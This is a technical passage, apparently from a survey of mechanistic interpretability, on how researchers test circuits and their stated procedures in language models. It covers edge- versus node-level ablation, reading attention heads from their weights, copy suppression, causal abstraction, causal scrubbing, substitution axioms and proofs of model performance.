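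A circuit's measured accuracy depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each node in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this node-level test with an edge-level test that keeps only the chosen edges. For the strict core, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the node-level test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, so a core that fails almost completely with only its own edges can look nearly perfect under the node-level test.

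Miller and colleagues found that edge-level testing gave the indirect-object circuit a *higher* score. This is compatible with the other study's result because the score measures how strongly the circuit favours the right name, and a score far above 100% is also a failure to match the model. In both studies, the node-level test includes connections that the published graph leaves out. Some of these presumably help the right answer and others work against it.

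A negative result like this is informative only if the method can detect a positive one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. One cue requires the model to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other requires it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models. In those six, the same pipeline found circuits that differed in both function and structure. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same pattern as the copying task.

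Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. The edges have a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band when the replacement values come from other inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to that kind of ablation because it vanishes under zero ablation. But the three larger models hardly perform the task under zero ablation, so an advantage would be hard to detect there. With averages as replacements, the gain on other bands in the largest model fell to 66% of the gain on the edges' own band, although the difference was not significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The answer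 may already be at that position by the layer where such a swap works, so the result is better evidence that the answer has a common format across bands than that the models compute it in a common way.

They acknowledge that their graphs do not separate token positions or features inside a head, so they could have missed specialisation at those levels. The study does show that a difference between two graphs is not enough to conclude that the underlying mechanisms differ.

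### What a passing test licenses

If a circuit passes, the researcher can claim that its edges do about as well as the whole model on the inputs tested, with the replacement values and measure used. This narrows the search from thousands of connections to a few hundred, which gives a starting point for explaining how the model does the task. The researcher cannot call it *the* circuit, because another run might return a different subgraph that passes equally well. If the test kept whole nodes, the claim covers those nodes and all their connections, even if the diagram shows only some of them.

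Passing this test also doesn't identify the procedure the subgraph implements, as the indirect-object circuit illustrates. Wang and colleagues predicted that a model relying on repetition would make more errors if both names repeated, so they added a sentence that mentions the right name again. In one such passage, John and Mary visit a store, Mary enjoys her day, and John then gives some milk to someone. The model has to name Mary as the recipient. As predicted, GPT-2 small made more errors on these passages, preferring the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. In a control where the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

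The three steps output nothing when run by hand on the same passage, because both names occur twice and the second step removes both. The model still ranks Mary above the other name about 77% of the time. It must be doing something that the three steps leave out, perhaps weighing the repetitions against each other, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand how it handles these cases. The score of 87% could not have revealed this mismatch, because the experiment that produced it did not use the three steps.

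## Finding what each component computes

The three steps fail on such passages partly because they describe what each group of heads does on one task, and many different computations could do the same job. Researchers therefore have to work out which computation each group performs.

### Role names and operations

A role name, such as "Name Mover Head", describes what a component contributes to a behaviour, while an operation is a function with a stated input, transformation and output. If a programmer who had only the description could write code that predicts the component's output on a new input, the description specifies an operation and not just a role.

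"S-Inhibition Head" fails this test. The programmer would know that the head turns other heads away from a repeated name, but not what it has to write to do so. "Name Mover Head" does better, because Wang and colleagues showed that these heads raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. But the programmer would still need a rule for choosing which name to attend to, and "the one that isn't repeated" only restates the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

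### Reading an attention head from its weights

Attention heads are the easiest components to describe as operations, because researchers can turn their weights into tables with one row and one column per token. Take a head in the first layer of a model without MLPs. Write $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the *unembedding* matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues multiply out two products:

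$$W_E^T W_{QK} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

Each entry in the first matrix is the attention score that the current token (row) gives to a token it could read (column). Each entry in the second is how much the head adds to the logit of a possible next token (row) if it attends only to the column's token.

Here are parts of both tables for an invented head. First the attention scores:

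| Current token | reads "keep" | reads "dogs" | reads "at" | reads "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Then the effects on the next token:

| Next token | after reading "keep" | after reading "dogs" | after reading "at" | after reading "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To predict the head's output on "keep dogs at":

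1. Find the row for the current token, "at". The scores for "keep", "dogs" and "at" are 4, 0 and 0.
2. Apply softmax. The attention weights are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.
3. Multiply each column of the second table by its weight and add them up. The head adds 1.93 to the logit of "bay", 2.89 to "mind" and 0.02 to "dogs".

So this head favours "keep dogs at mind" over "keep dogs at bay". Elhage and colleagues found many such mistakes in their one-layer models. The first table links the current token to the token read, and the second links the token read to the predicted next token, but neither links all three. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. A role name such as "phrase-completing head" would not reveal these errors.

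In a real model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look for patterns. For example, if a head copies, the diagonal of the second table is mostly positive, because attending to a token raises that token's logit. By a related measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the one-layer models mainly copy. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a large database, where the method is clear but there is too much content for anyone to keep in mind.

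The tables also do not cover heads that attend by position, and scores in different rows are not comparable. In deeper models, a later head reads the output of earlier components as well as the token embeddings, so the researcher has to work out what to put in place of $W_E$.

### The copy-suppression head

Researchers had described two roles for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small before anyone identified the operation behind them. On the indirect-object task it is a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. On repeated random tokens it acts like an induction head in reverse, lowering the logit of the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a single operation that accounts for both. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that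 appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

According to this description, the head's query depends on the model's current *prediction*, so McDougall and colleagues used $W_U$ on the query side of the first table. For the tokens being read, they used the output of the first MLP, which represents tokens better than the raw embedding in this model:

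$$W_U W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

In the first table, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, meaning that a predicted token attends most strongly to itself. In the second, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the first result might simply have reflected the head matching similar tokens. As a control, McDougall and colleagues used ordinary token representations on both sides, and the diagonal stood out much less.

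They then deleted everything the head does that the description doesn't cover. From each token the head reads, they kept only the part of its output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the reads from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. To score the result, they compared KL divergences from the normal model's output:

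$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{filtered}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

Here $\overline{D}_{\text{filtered}}$ is the average divergence with the filtered head, and $\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}$ is the average divergence with the head's direct effect on the output replaced by its mean. The score was 76.9% on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Filtering only what the head reads gave 95.2%, and filtering only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from filtering what it writes.

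This is an early example of replacing a head with a description, and it covers ordinary text instead of one task. The replacement is only partial because the filtered head still uses the model's own attention weights and output strengths. The description specifies which token the head suppresses but not by how much, and McDougall and colleagues say that they cannot explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts. They also tried restricting the query to the directions of predicted tokens, which preserved less of the head's effect, so the query must depend on something besides the predictions.

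### Fitting a function to an MLP

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units. Unit $u$ reads the residual vector $z$ at its position (after a rescaling step) and adds

$$\phi(w_u \cdot z)\, c_u$$

to the stream. The vector $w_u$ determines what drives the unit, $c_u$ determines what it writes, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. The formula is already exact, but it uses hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. To describe the operation, a researcher picks a few meaningful quantities that the unit might depend on, records these quantities and the unit's output on many inputs, fits a formula, and checks it on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

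Suppose a unit's output depends on two quantities, $x$ and $y$. The output is 1 when both are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. The formulas $xy$ and $\max(0, x+y-1)$ both fit these four cases, but at $x=2, y=0$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. If $x$ and $y are only ever 0 or 1 in the model, the difference doesn't matter and a Boolean function is enough. Otherwise, the researcher has to test values between and beyond 0 and 1.

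This is harder than reading a head's tables. When a head's attention pattern is fixed, its output for a mixture of tokens is the same mixture of its outputs for each token, so a table of single tokens is enough. The unit in the example gives 0 for $x$ alone and 0 for $y$ alone but 1 for both together, so testing each input separately is not enough.

Choosing the quantities is also difficult. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tried to read what drives each unit from the weights of a model built like GPT-2 small. This method identified 58.9% of a unit's eight strongest inputs, 37 times better than chance. But about three quarters of what drives a unit consists of concepts that earlier components have built, which don't correspond to any category of tokens. The researcher has to work out what these concepts are first.

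The usual choice of activation function $\phi$ causes part of the difficulty. GPT-2 uses GELU, which dips slightly before it rises, so two different inputs can produce the same output. Oskin trained similar models with functions that only rise, and their units' inputs were much easier to read.

### How a node combines its inputs

The unit in the example needs both of its inputs, but a circuit graph would show the same two arrows if either were enough. The XOR procedures at the start also differed in this way, since node C was an AND of A and B in one and an OR in the other.

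*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts such combinations into three types of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving node has its effect only if every sender is intact. In an OR gate, one intact sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately. The paper illustrates the gates with a toy model in which two heads feed one nonlinear unit. Each head writes 1, except in the ADDER, where the second writes 1.5. If $s$ is the sum of the unit's inputs, the unit computes $\max(0, s-1)$ for AND, $1-\max(0, 1-s)$ for OR and $\max(0, s)$ for ADDER.

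| First head | Second head | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| ablated | intact | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| intact | ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can start from the top row and remove one input, or start from the bottom row and restore one.

| Gate | Remove one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 |
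| OR | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | output falls from 2.5 to 1.5 or 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 or 1.5 |

Most circuit searches only remove inputs, so they find complete AND and ADDER gates but miss parts of OR gates. When an OR gate has two senders, ACDC keeps the one it visits last, and a learned mask keeps one or the other depending on the mask's starting values. Attribution patching misses both because it scores each edge with all the others intact.

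Chen and colleagues ran all three methods in both directions on GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. In the indirect-object circuit, AND gates mostly join different groups of heads. For example, an Induction Head needs both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. OR gates nearly always join heads from the same group, such as several Induction Heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head, as one would expect of backups. ADDER gates contribute most to the output and often involve MLPs.

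Searching in both directions also gave more complete circuits. At the same number of edges, ablating them damaged the model more than ablating circuits found by removal alone, and they were more similar across 30 random seeds. The proportions of the gate types are less informative because they depend on the method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of each type, while the learned mask found mostly ADDER edges.

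The labels are reliable only if the two searches that produce them are. If one search returns many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues kept the number of edges equal. They also acknowledge that the method cannot capture XOR. Removing one of an XOR gate's two inputs changes the output, and so does restoring one, so the rule would label the gate an ADDER. A gate type also describes only what happens when a signal is present or absent. Many functions share the same pattern, as $xy$ and $\max(0, x+y-1)$ do, so the gate type narrows down the operation without fully specifying it.

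### Writing programs for attention heads

Working out by hand what one attention head computes, as McDougall and colleagues did, takes a long time. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to do this for all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a Python function for each head that takes a sentence and returns a full attention matrix. Its prompt summarized the strongest 2.5% of the head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model was then shown where the function had done best and worst, and could revise it once. The whole library of functions cost about $150 to produce.

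Hayes and colleagues scored each program by how much its attention matrix $\hat{A}$ overlaps with the real one, $A$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

The score (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match. If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the program puts all its attention on the first, the score for that row is 0.8/1.2, about 0.67.

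They then matched each head with the best program in the library for its model, whichever head the program had been written for. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. Choosing it raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives higher averages, 69% and 74%.)

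To test the programs, Hayes and colleagues ran each model with some of its attention matrices replaced by the programs' output, starting with the best matches. This replaces a head's QK part but keeps the trained weights of its OV part, so a program specifies where the head attends but not what it writes. The program also computes attention directly from the text, whereas the real head computes it from the residual stream. If earlier heads supply the information that guides a head's attention, the program bypasses that step of the algorithm.

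Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs in the three models other than BERT raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. Zeroing the heads' output is a more useful comparison because it shows what happens without any explanation. The programs did better than zeroing at every level tested in GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama they did better only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

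Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads with programs caused no significant loss on six multiple-choice benchmarks. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone in GPT-2 small and about a third in TinyLlama. For most of that range, then, these benchmarks cannot distinguish a good program from no head at all. Hayes and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that share of heads. Each benchmark also has only 200 questions, which gives a single accuracy figure a standard error of up to about 3.5 percentage points. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs reproduce something the models use.

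A substantial fraction of heads had no good match, scoring below 0.6, and most of BERT's heads scored low. Hayes and colleagues suggest that BERT's heads are harder to match because they can read in both directions.

A high score can also be misleading. Many of the best programs in GPT-2 small attend to the first token, which is where induction heads tend to attend when they find no match. Suppose a head finds a match at one position in ten and otherwise attends to the first token. A program that always attends to the first token gets nine rows right and one completely wrong, for a score of 9/11, or 0.82. The program would count as a good approximation even though it omits the head's only function, attending to matches. Hayes and colleagues note that many heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

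### Where descriptions go wrong

Researchers often begin with the examples on which a component is most active, which can make a description seem more accurate than it is. McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of predictions on which head 10.7 mattered most, and 80% of the sample fitted copy suppression. Their filtered head also preserved 88.1% of the effect in the top 1% of cases, compared with 76.9% overall. The contrast is sharper for MLP units, where Oskin's readings from the weights did well on the eight strongest inputs but fell below chance on lower-ranked ones. A sample that also includes weak and inactive cases gives a fairer test.

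A component may also have several functions. Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in words the tokenizer sometimes splits, such as "Ralph", which is one token after a space but otherwise becomes "R" and "alph". Missing a rare function barely lowers a description's average score, so a description of only the most common function can still score well. We also can't tell from a score of 76.9% whether the remaining 23.1% comes from a second function or from an imprecise description of the first.

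The description may also hold only on the inputs that researchers used to find it. "Lowers the logit of the name it reads" was accurate for head 10.7 on the indirect-object task, but that task could not have shown that the head does the same to the word "love". *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* reports a similar case, in which some heads suppress copying in general. When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, these heads help the model state the fact, so they look as if they suppress false statements. But strengthening them can suppress correct facts as well. A researcher who used only false prompts could not have told the two descriptions apart. The heads' behaviour also varied with the subject matter, especially in larger models, so a description that holds for one subject still needs testing on others.

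## Testing whether the stated procedure is enough

The 87% score for Wang and colleagues' circuit tested its heads, not the description of them. To test a description, researchers have to either derive a prediction from it and compare it with what the network does, or replace a component of the network with the operation described.

Some of these tests check more of the description than others. An interchange intervention checks how one intermediate value affects the output. Causal scrubbing checks all the claims about which information matters at every node together. Substitution runs the stated operations inside the model. A proof of performance has to cover every possible input.

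### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three integers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that one node computes $a+b$ and that later layers add $c$. To test this, we run the network on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on a *source* input, (4, 5, 9). We then run the base input again, but replace the node's activation with the one from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the node now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

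*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[M(b_k \mid s_k) = P(b_k \mid s_k)\right].$$

Here $M(b \mid s)$ is the network's answer on base $b$ when the node takes its activation from source $s$, and $P(b \mid s)$ is the procedure's answer on $b$ when the variable $a+b$ takes its value from $s$.

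The choice of pairs matters. Three networks that differ in what the node actually holds would give the answers below on the base (1, 2, 3).

| Source | Node holds $a+b$ | Node holds $b+c$ | Node holds $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (4, 2, 9) | 9 | 12 | 9 |

A network that first adds $b$ and $c$ also answers 12 on the source (4, 5, 6), because $a$ and $c$ both differ from the base by 3. A researcher who tried only that pair would wrongly count the result as support for $a+b$. With random digits from 0 to 9, the $b+c$ network would pass the test on about 7% of pairs and the network that stores only $a$ would pass on 10%, so testing a large random sample would expose both.

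If a network's node stores $a$ and $b$ separately and the network adds them later, copying the node's whole activation cannot reveal this, whichever input pairs are sampled. The copy moves both numbers, so the answer is right on every pair and the IIA is 100%, even though the node has not added anything. Detecting this would require finding the part of the activation that carries $a$ and copying only that part.

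The theory behind the test is *causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. A procedure is an abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the procedure's variables so that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers can't try every intervention, so they set variables only to values that some input produces, as in the table.

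### When the map does the computing

In a real network, a layer's activation is a long vector that may encode both $a+b$ and $c$. Copying the whole vector from (4, 5, 9) would then copy $c$ too, and the network would answer 18. The researcher needs an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to $a+b$. The researcher then applies the map to the base and source activations, replaces only the base's assigned coordinates with the source's, and maps the result back.

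Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to adjust the map until the patched network gives the answers that the procedure predicts. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. The method allows only rotations of the activation space, so each variable has to occupy a linear subspace.

A more flexible map can make almost any procedure pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that:

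- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- for every answer, each layer has some activation that would produce it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's output, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

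They also showed that training can find such maps. In one experiment on the names task, they tested a simple procedure in which a single variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Using a non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The procedure also aligned, though less closely, with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

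Another experiment used a small network that decides whether two equality tests agree, $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two equalities are available in earlier layers and harder to find later. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the equalities were available. IIA was over 80% even before the network was trained.

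The most direct defence of causal abstraction is that its users already restrict the map. The theorem does not cover linear maps, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model the linear IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy through training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn some of the task. There is also good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

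Another answer is to require that the map generalize. The non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names, as expected if it had memorized names instead of finding a variable. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard also link the question to generalization and prediction in a 2025 defence of causal abstraction as an account of computation. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In the equality network, for example, a procedure that first copies $x_1$ stayed at around 50% even with the non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small.

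So an IIA score means little unless the paper also says what kind of map produced it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to state such assumptions openly. The two they name for causal abstraction are that the correspondence holds under intervention and that the search found a real alignment, not a statistical artefact. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. None of the ten hand-picked papers in a smaller audit, which covered the main text, had one either. For interchange tests, an easy safeguard would be to report the score that the same kind of map achieves on an untrained copy of the network.

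### Causal scrubbing

Researchers use an interchange intervention to change a variable and test a prediction about how the answer will change. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, instead involves changing everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis and testing whether performance stays the same.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, illustrate the method with a model that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D checks whether either is. The third number and a further node, C, are supposed to make no difference. Suppose the model is running on (5, 6, 7), and take (8, 0, 4) as a second input. The hypothesis then permits these swaps:

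- A may take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- B may not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- D may, because each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two places.
- C may take its activation from any input at all.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. It first rewrites the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. It then works backwards from the output, choosing for each node a random input that agrees with the claimed value there. Because the copies are separate, node A can receive its first number from one example and its second and third from another.

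Chan and colleagues usually measure performance by the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the right answers. The score is the fraction of the loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels, which corresponds to a hypothesis that nothing in the model matters. A score of 100% means that the swaps did not increase the loss.

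### The bracket-balancing model

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with three layers of two heads that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. On random strings it is right 99.99% of the time. They believed that it runs two tests:

1. The *count test*: the string has equally many opening and closing brackets, and starts with an opening one.
2. The *horizon test*: reading from the right, opening brackets never make up more than half of those read so far.

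The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test at the first step because its last bracket is an opening one. According to the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the count test, and head 2.1 outputs the result of the horizon test.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts only; 2.1 runs the horizon test | 88% |
| The same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check the opening bracket | 93% |
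| 1.0 and 2.0 also get their counts from head 0.0, at the first bracket | 88% |
| Control for the previous row: head 0.0's output comes from a random input | 84% |
| The most detailed version | 72% |

The test helped refine the description. Adding the check on the opening bracket raised the score by five points, though the original score of 88% gave no sign that this check was missing. Using a wrong feature lowers the score only slightly if it nearly always agrees with the right one. The more detailed versions scored lower because they permit more swaps, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

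The percentages overstate how well the hypotheses perform. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignores its input and always predicts a 26% chance of balance has a loss of 0.573, or 87% on the scale above. The two hypotheses at 88% therefore barely beat a constant guess, and the most detailed version, with a loss of 1.22, does much worse. A constant guess scores as high as 87% because the real model is very confident, which makes the loss on shuffled labels very large (4.30).

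The team agreed that the table should have included this comparison. They replied that a scrubbed model can carry real information and still have a high loss, because it remains as confident as the original when it is wrong. They expected, but did not show, that rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess, which is plausible. One of the developers later admitted being unsure how to interpret the scores. The differences between hypotheses seem more trustworthy than the scores themselves, and the comparison with the 84% control is sobering because head 0.0 accounts for only four points.

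Causal scrubbing also cannot detect some errors in a description, and changing the scale would not fix this. Suppose a node stores $1/x$ but is described as storing $x$, with later steps adjusted to match. Two inputs agree on $x$ exactly when they agree on $1/x$, so both descriptions permit the same swaps and get the same score. Interchange interventions cannot distinguish them either. Chan and colleagues accept that their test will not eliminate every wrong hypothesis. Their correspondence between graphs specifies which node goes with which variable, but not how to translate between their values.

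### Substituting the stated operations

Palumbo and colleagues use an idea from program analysis to translate between a network's activations and the procedure's variables. An *abstraction map*, $\alpha$, turns activations into values of the variables, and a *concretization map*, $\gamma$, turns those values back into activations. With both maps, a researcher can run part of the procedure, convert the result into activations, and have the network compute the rest.

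We split the model $t$ into components $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the procedure into matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Let $t_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ components run in order, $t_{>i}$ the rest, and $h_{\le i}$ the first $i$ steps. Four axioms must hold for every $i$, each with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the inputs $x$.

**Prefix equivalence.** Run the procedure from the start, and its variables match what $\alpha$ reads from the model at the same point:

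$$\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)).$$

**Component equivalence.** The same, but the step starts from what the model had actually computed just before it:

$$\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x))).$$

**Prefix replaceability.** Run the first $i$ steps of the procedure, write the result into the model, and the model's final answer stays the same:

$$t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)))).$$

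**Component replaceability.** Replace only component $i$ with its step, and the answer again stays the same:

$$t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x))))).$$

In the adding network, step 1 computes $a+b$ and passes on $c$, and step 2 adds the two. Suppose the network makes an error on (1, 2, 3), so that $\alpha_1$ gives 4 for the first sum instead of 3, and the network outputs 7. Component equivalence holds for step 2, because 4 + 3 is 7. Prefix equivalence fails, because the procedure run from the beginning gives 6. Prefix replaceability also fails, because it compares the result with the model's output, not with the correct answer. If the aim is to describe the model, the procedure should fail these two tests even though its answer is correct.

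Checking the axioms takes little compute. Researchers run test inputs, count the violations and put a confidence limit on $\varepsilon$. With no violations in 300 inputs, for example, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The check tests whether values are equal, so researchers must first round or group continuous values, and their choice can change the result. When Palumbo and colleagues checked a modular-addition model, one step matched perfectly under one way of grouping values and not at all when they rounded to one decimal place.

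They also list two stricter requirements that they did not test. The procedure should compile into a network with the same weights as the model, or at least with the same architecture.

### How small errors add up

Published analyses often check components one at a time. If each step has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ by component equivalence, the worst case is that the errors fall on different inputs, so that after $i$ steps the procedure disagrees with the model on a share $i\varepsilon$ of them. If the errors are independent, the share is up to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^i$. With an error rate of 1% per step:

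| Steps | Worst case | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

So a researcher could explain each of a hundred components with 99% accuracy and still have no guarantee about the whole model. For the replaceability axioms, even this weak bound holds only if $\gamma$ exactly undoes $\alpha$ and every component of the model is invertible.

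Errors can also shrink as they pass through later steps, which is another reason to measure them instead of relying on a bound. Palumbo and colleagues added errors to their description of a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The first step of the description reads ten clauses from the formula, and they replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time. That step's error rate rose from almost nothing to about 9.5%, close to what ten independent 1% chances would give. The component scores of the two later steps did not change, because those tests start from the model's real activations. The prefix score of the last step rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%. That step answers "true" if at least one of 34 values is true, so it often gives the same answer despite earlier mistakes.

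### What substitution can miss

The maps can still perform computation that belongs to the procedure. If the maps are unrestricted, the axioms do not distinguish $x$ from $1/x$, since $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ can take the reciprocal. Requiring both maps to be linear solves this case, because a straight line meets the curve $1/x$ in at most two points. It does not help with the node that stores $a$ and $b$ side by side. Addition is linear, so $\alpha$ can add the two numbers when it reads the node, and $\gamma$ can write any pair with the right sum. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms do not measure how much the maps compute. They leave it to the analyst to prefer an interpretation that keeps the computation in the procedure, which is sensible advice, but they do not provide a test for it.

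Redundant nodes, such as GPT-2 small's backup heads, can also hide a wrong description, because replacing only one of them may not change the answer. Replacing several nodes at once solves this problem, but the number of combinations grows so fast that Palumbo and colleagues say their version of this test cannot be run efficiently.

Trying to set up a substitution is often informative in itself. Palumbo and colleagues sketched how they would test the indirect-object circuit, but stopped because its description lacks details needed to write $h_i$. It does not specify how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job, or exactly how the S-Inhibition Heads encode what they pass on.

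### Proofs of performance

All the tests so far sample inputs, so they can miss rare failures. Sometimes a researcher can instead use the weights to prove something about every input. The logical-formula model has about $10^{20}$ possible input strings, too many to run. Palumbo and colleagues calculated the lowest attention score the final token could give any one token and the highest scores it could give the others. They used these scores to derive that, for any formula, the final token gives each of the 41 tokens between 2.09% and 2.85% of its attention in the first layer. Even attention would give each token 2.44%.

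Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to the accuracy of whole models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower bounds on the accuracy, measured over all inputs, of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

One can always prove such a bound by running the model on every possible input. With 64 possible tokens and four positions, that takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs, and each further position multiplies the number of runs by 64. The result is exact and requires no understanding of the model. An interpretation can make the proof shorter. If a head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, the proof can skip most combinations and bound how much attention the smaller numbers can draw away from the largest. A proof that considers tokens only three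 at a time has $64^3$, or 262,144, cases, but its bound is looser because it has to allow for worst cases that may never occur together.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the small leftover part of the weights that fits no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these leftovers all harm performance, and the resulting errors compound from one operation to the next.

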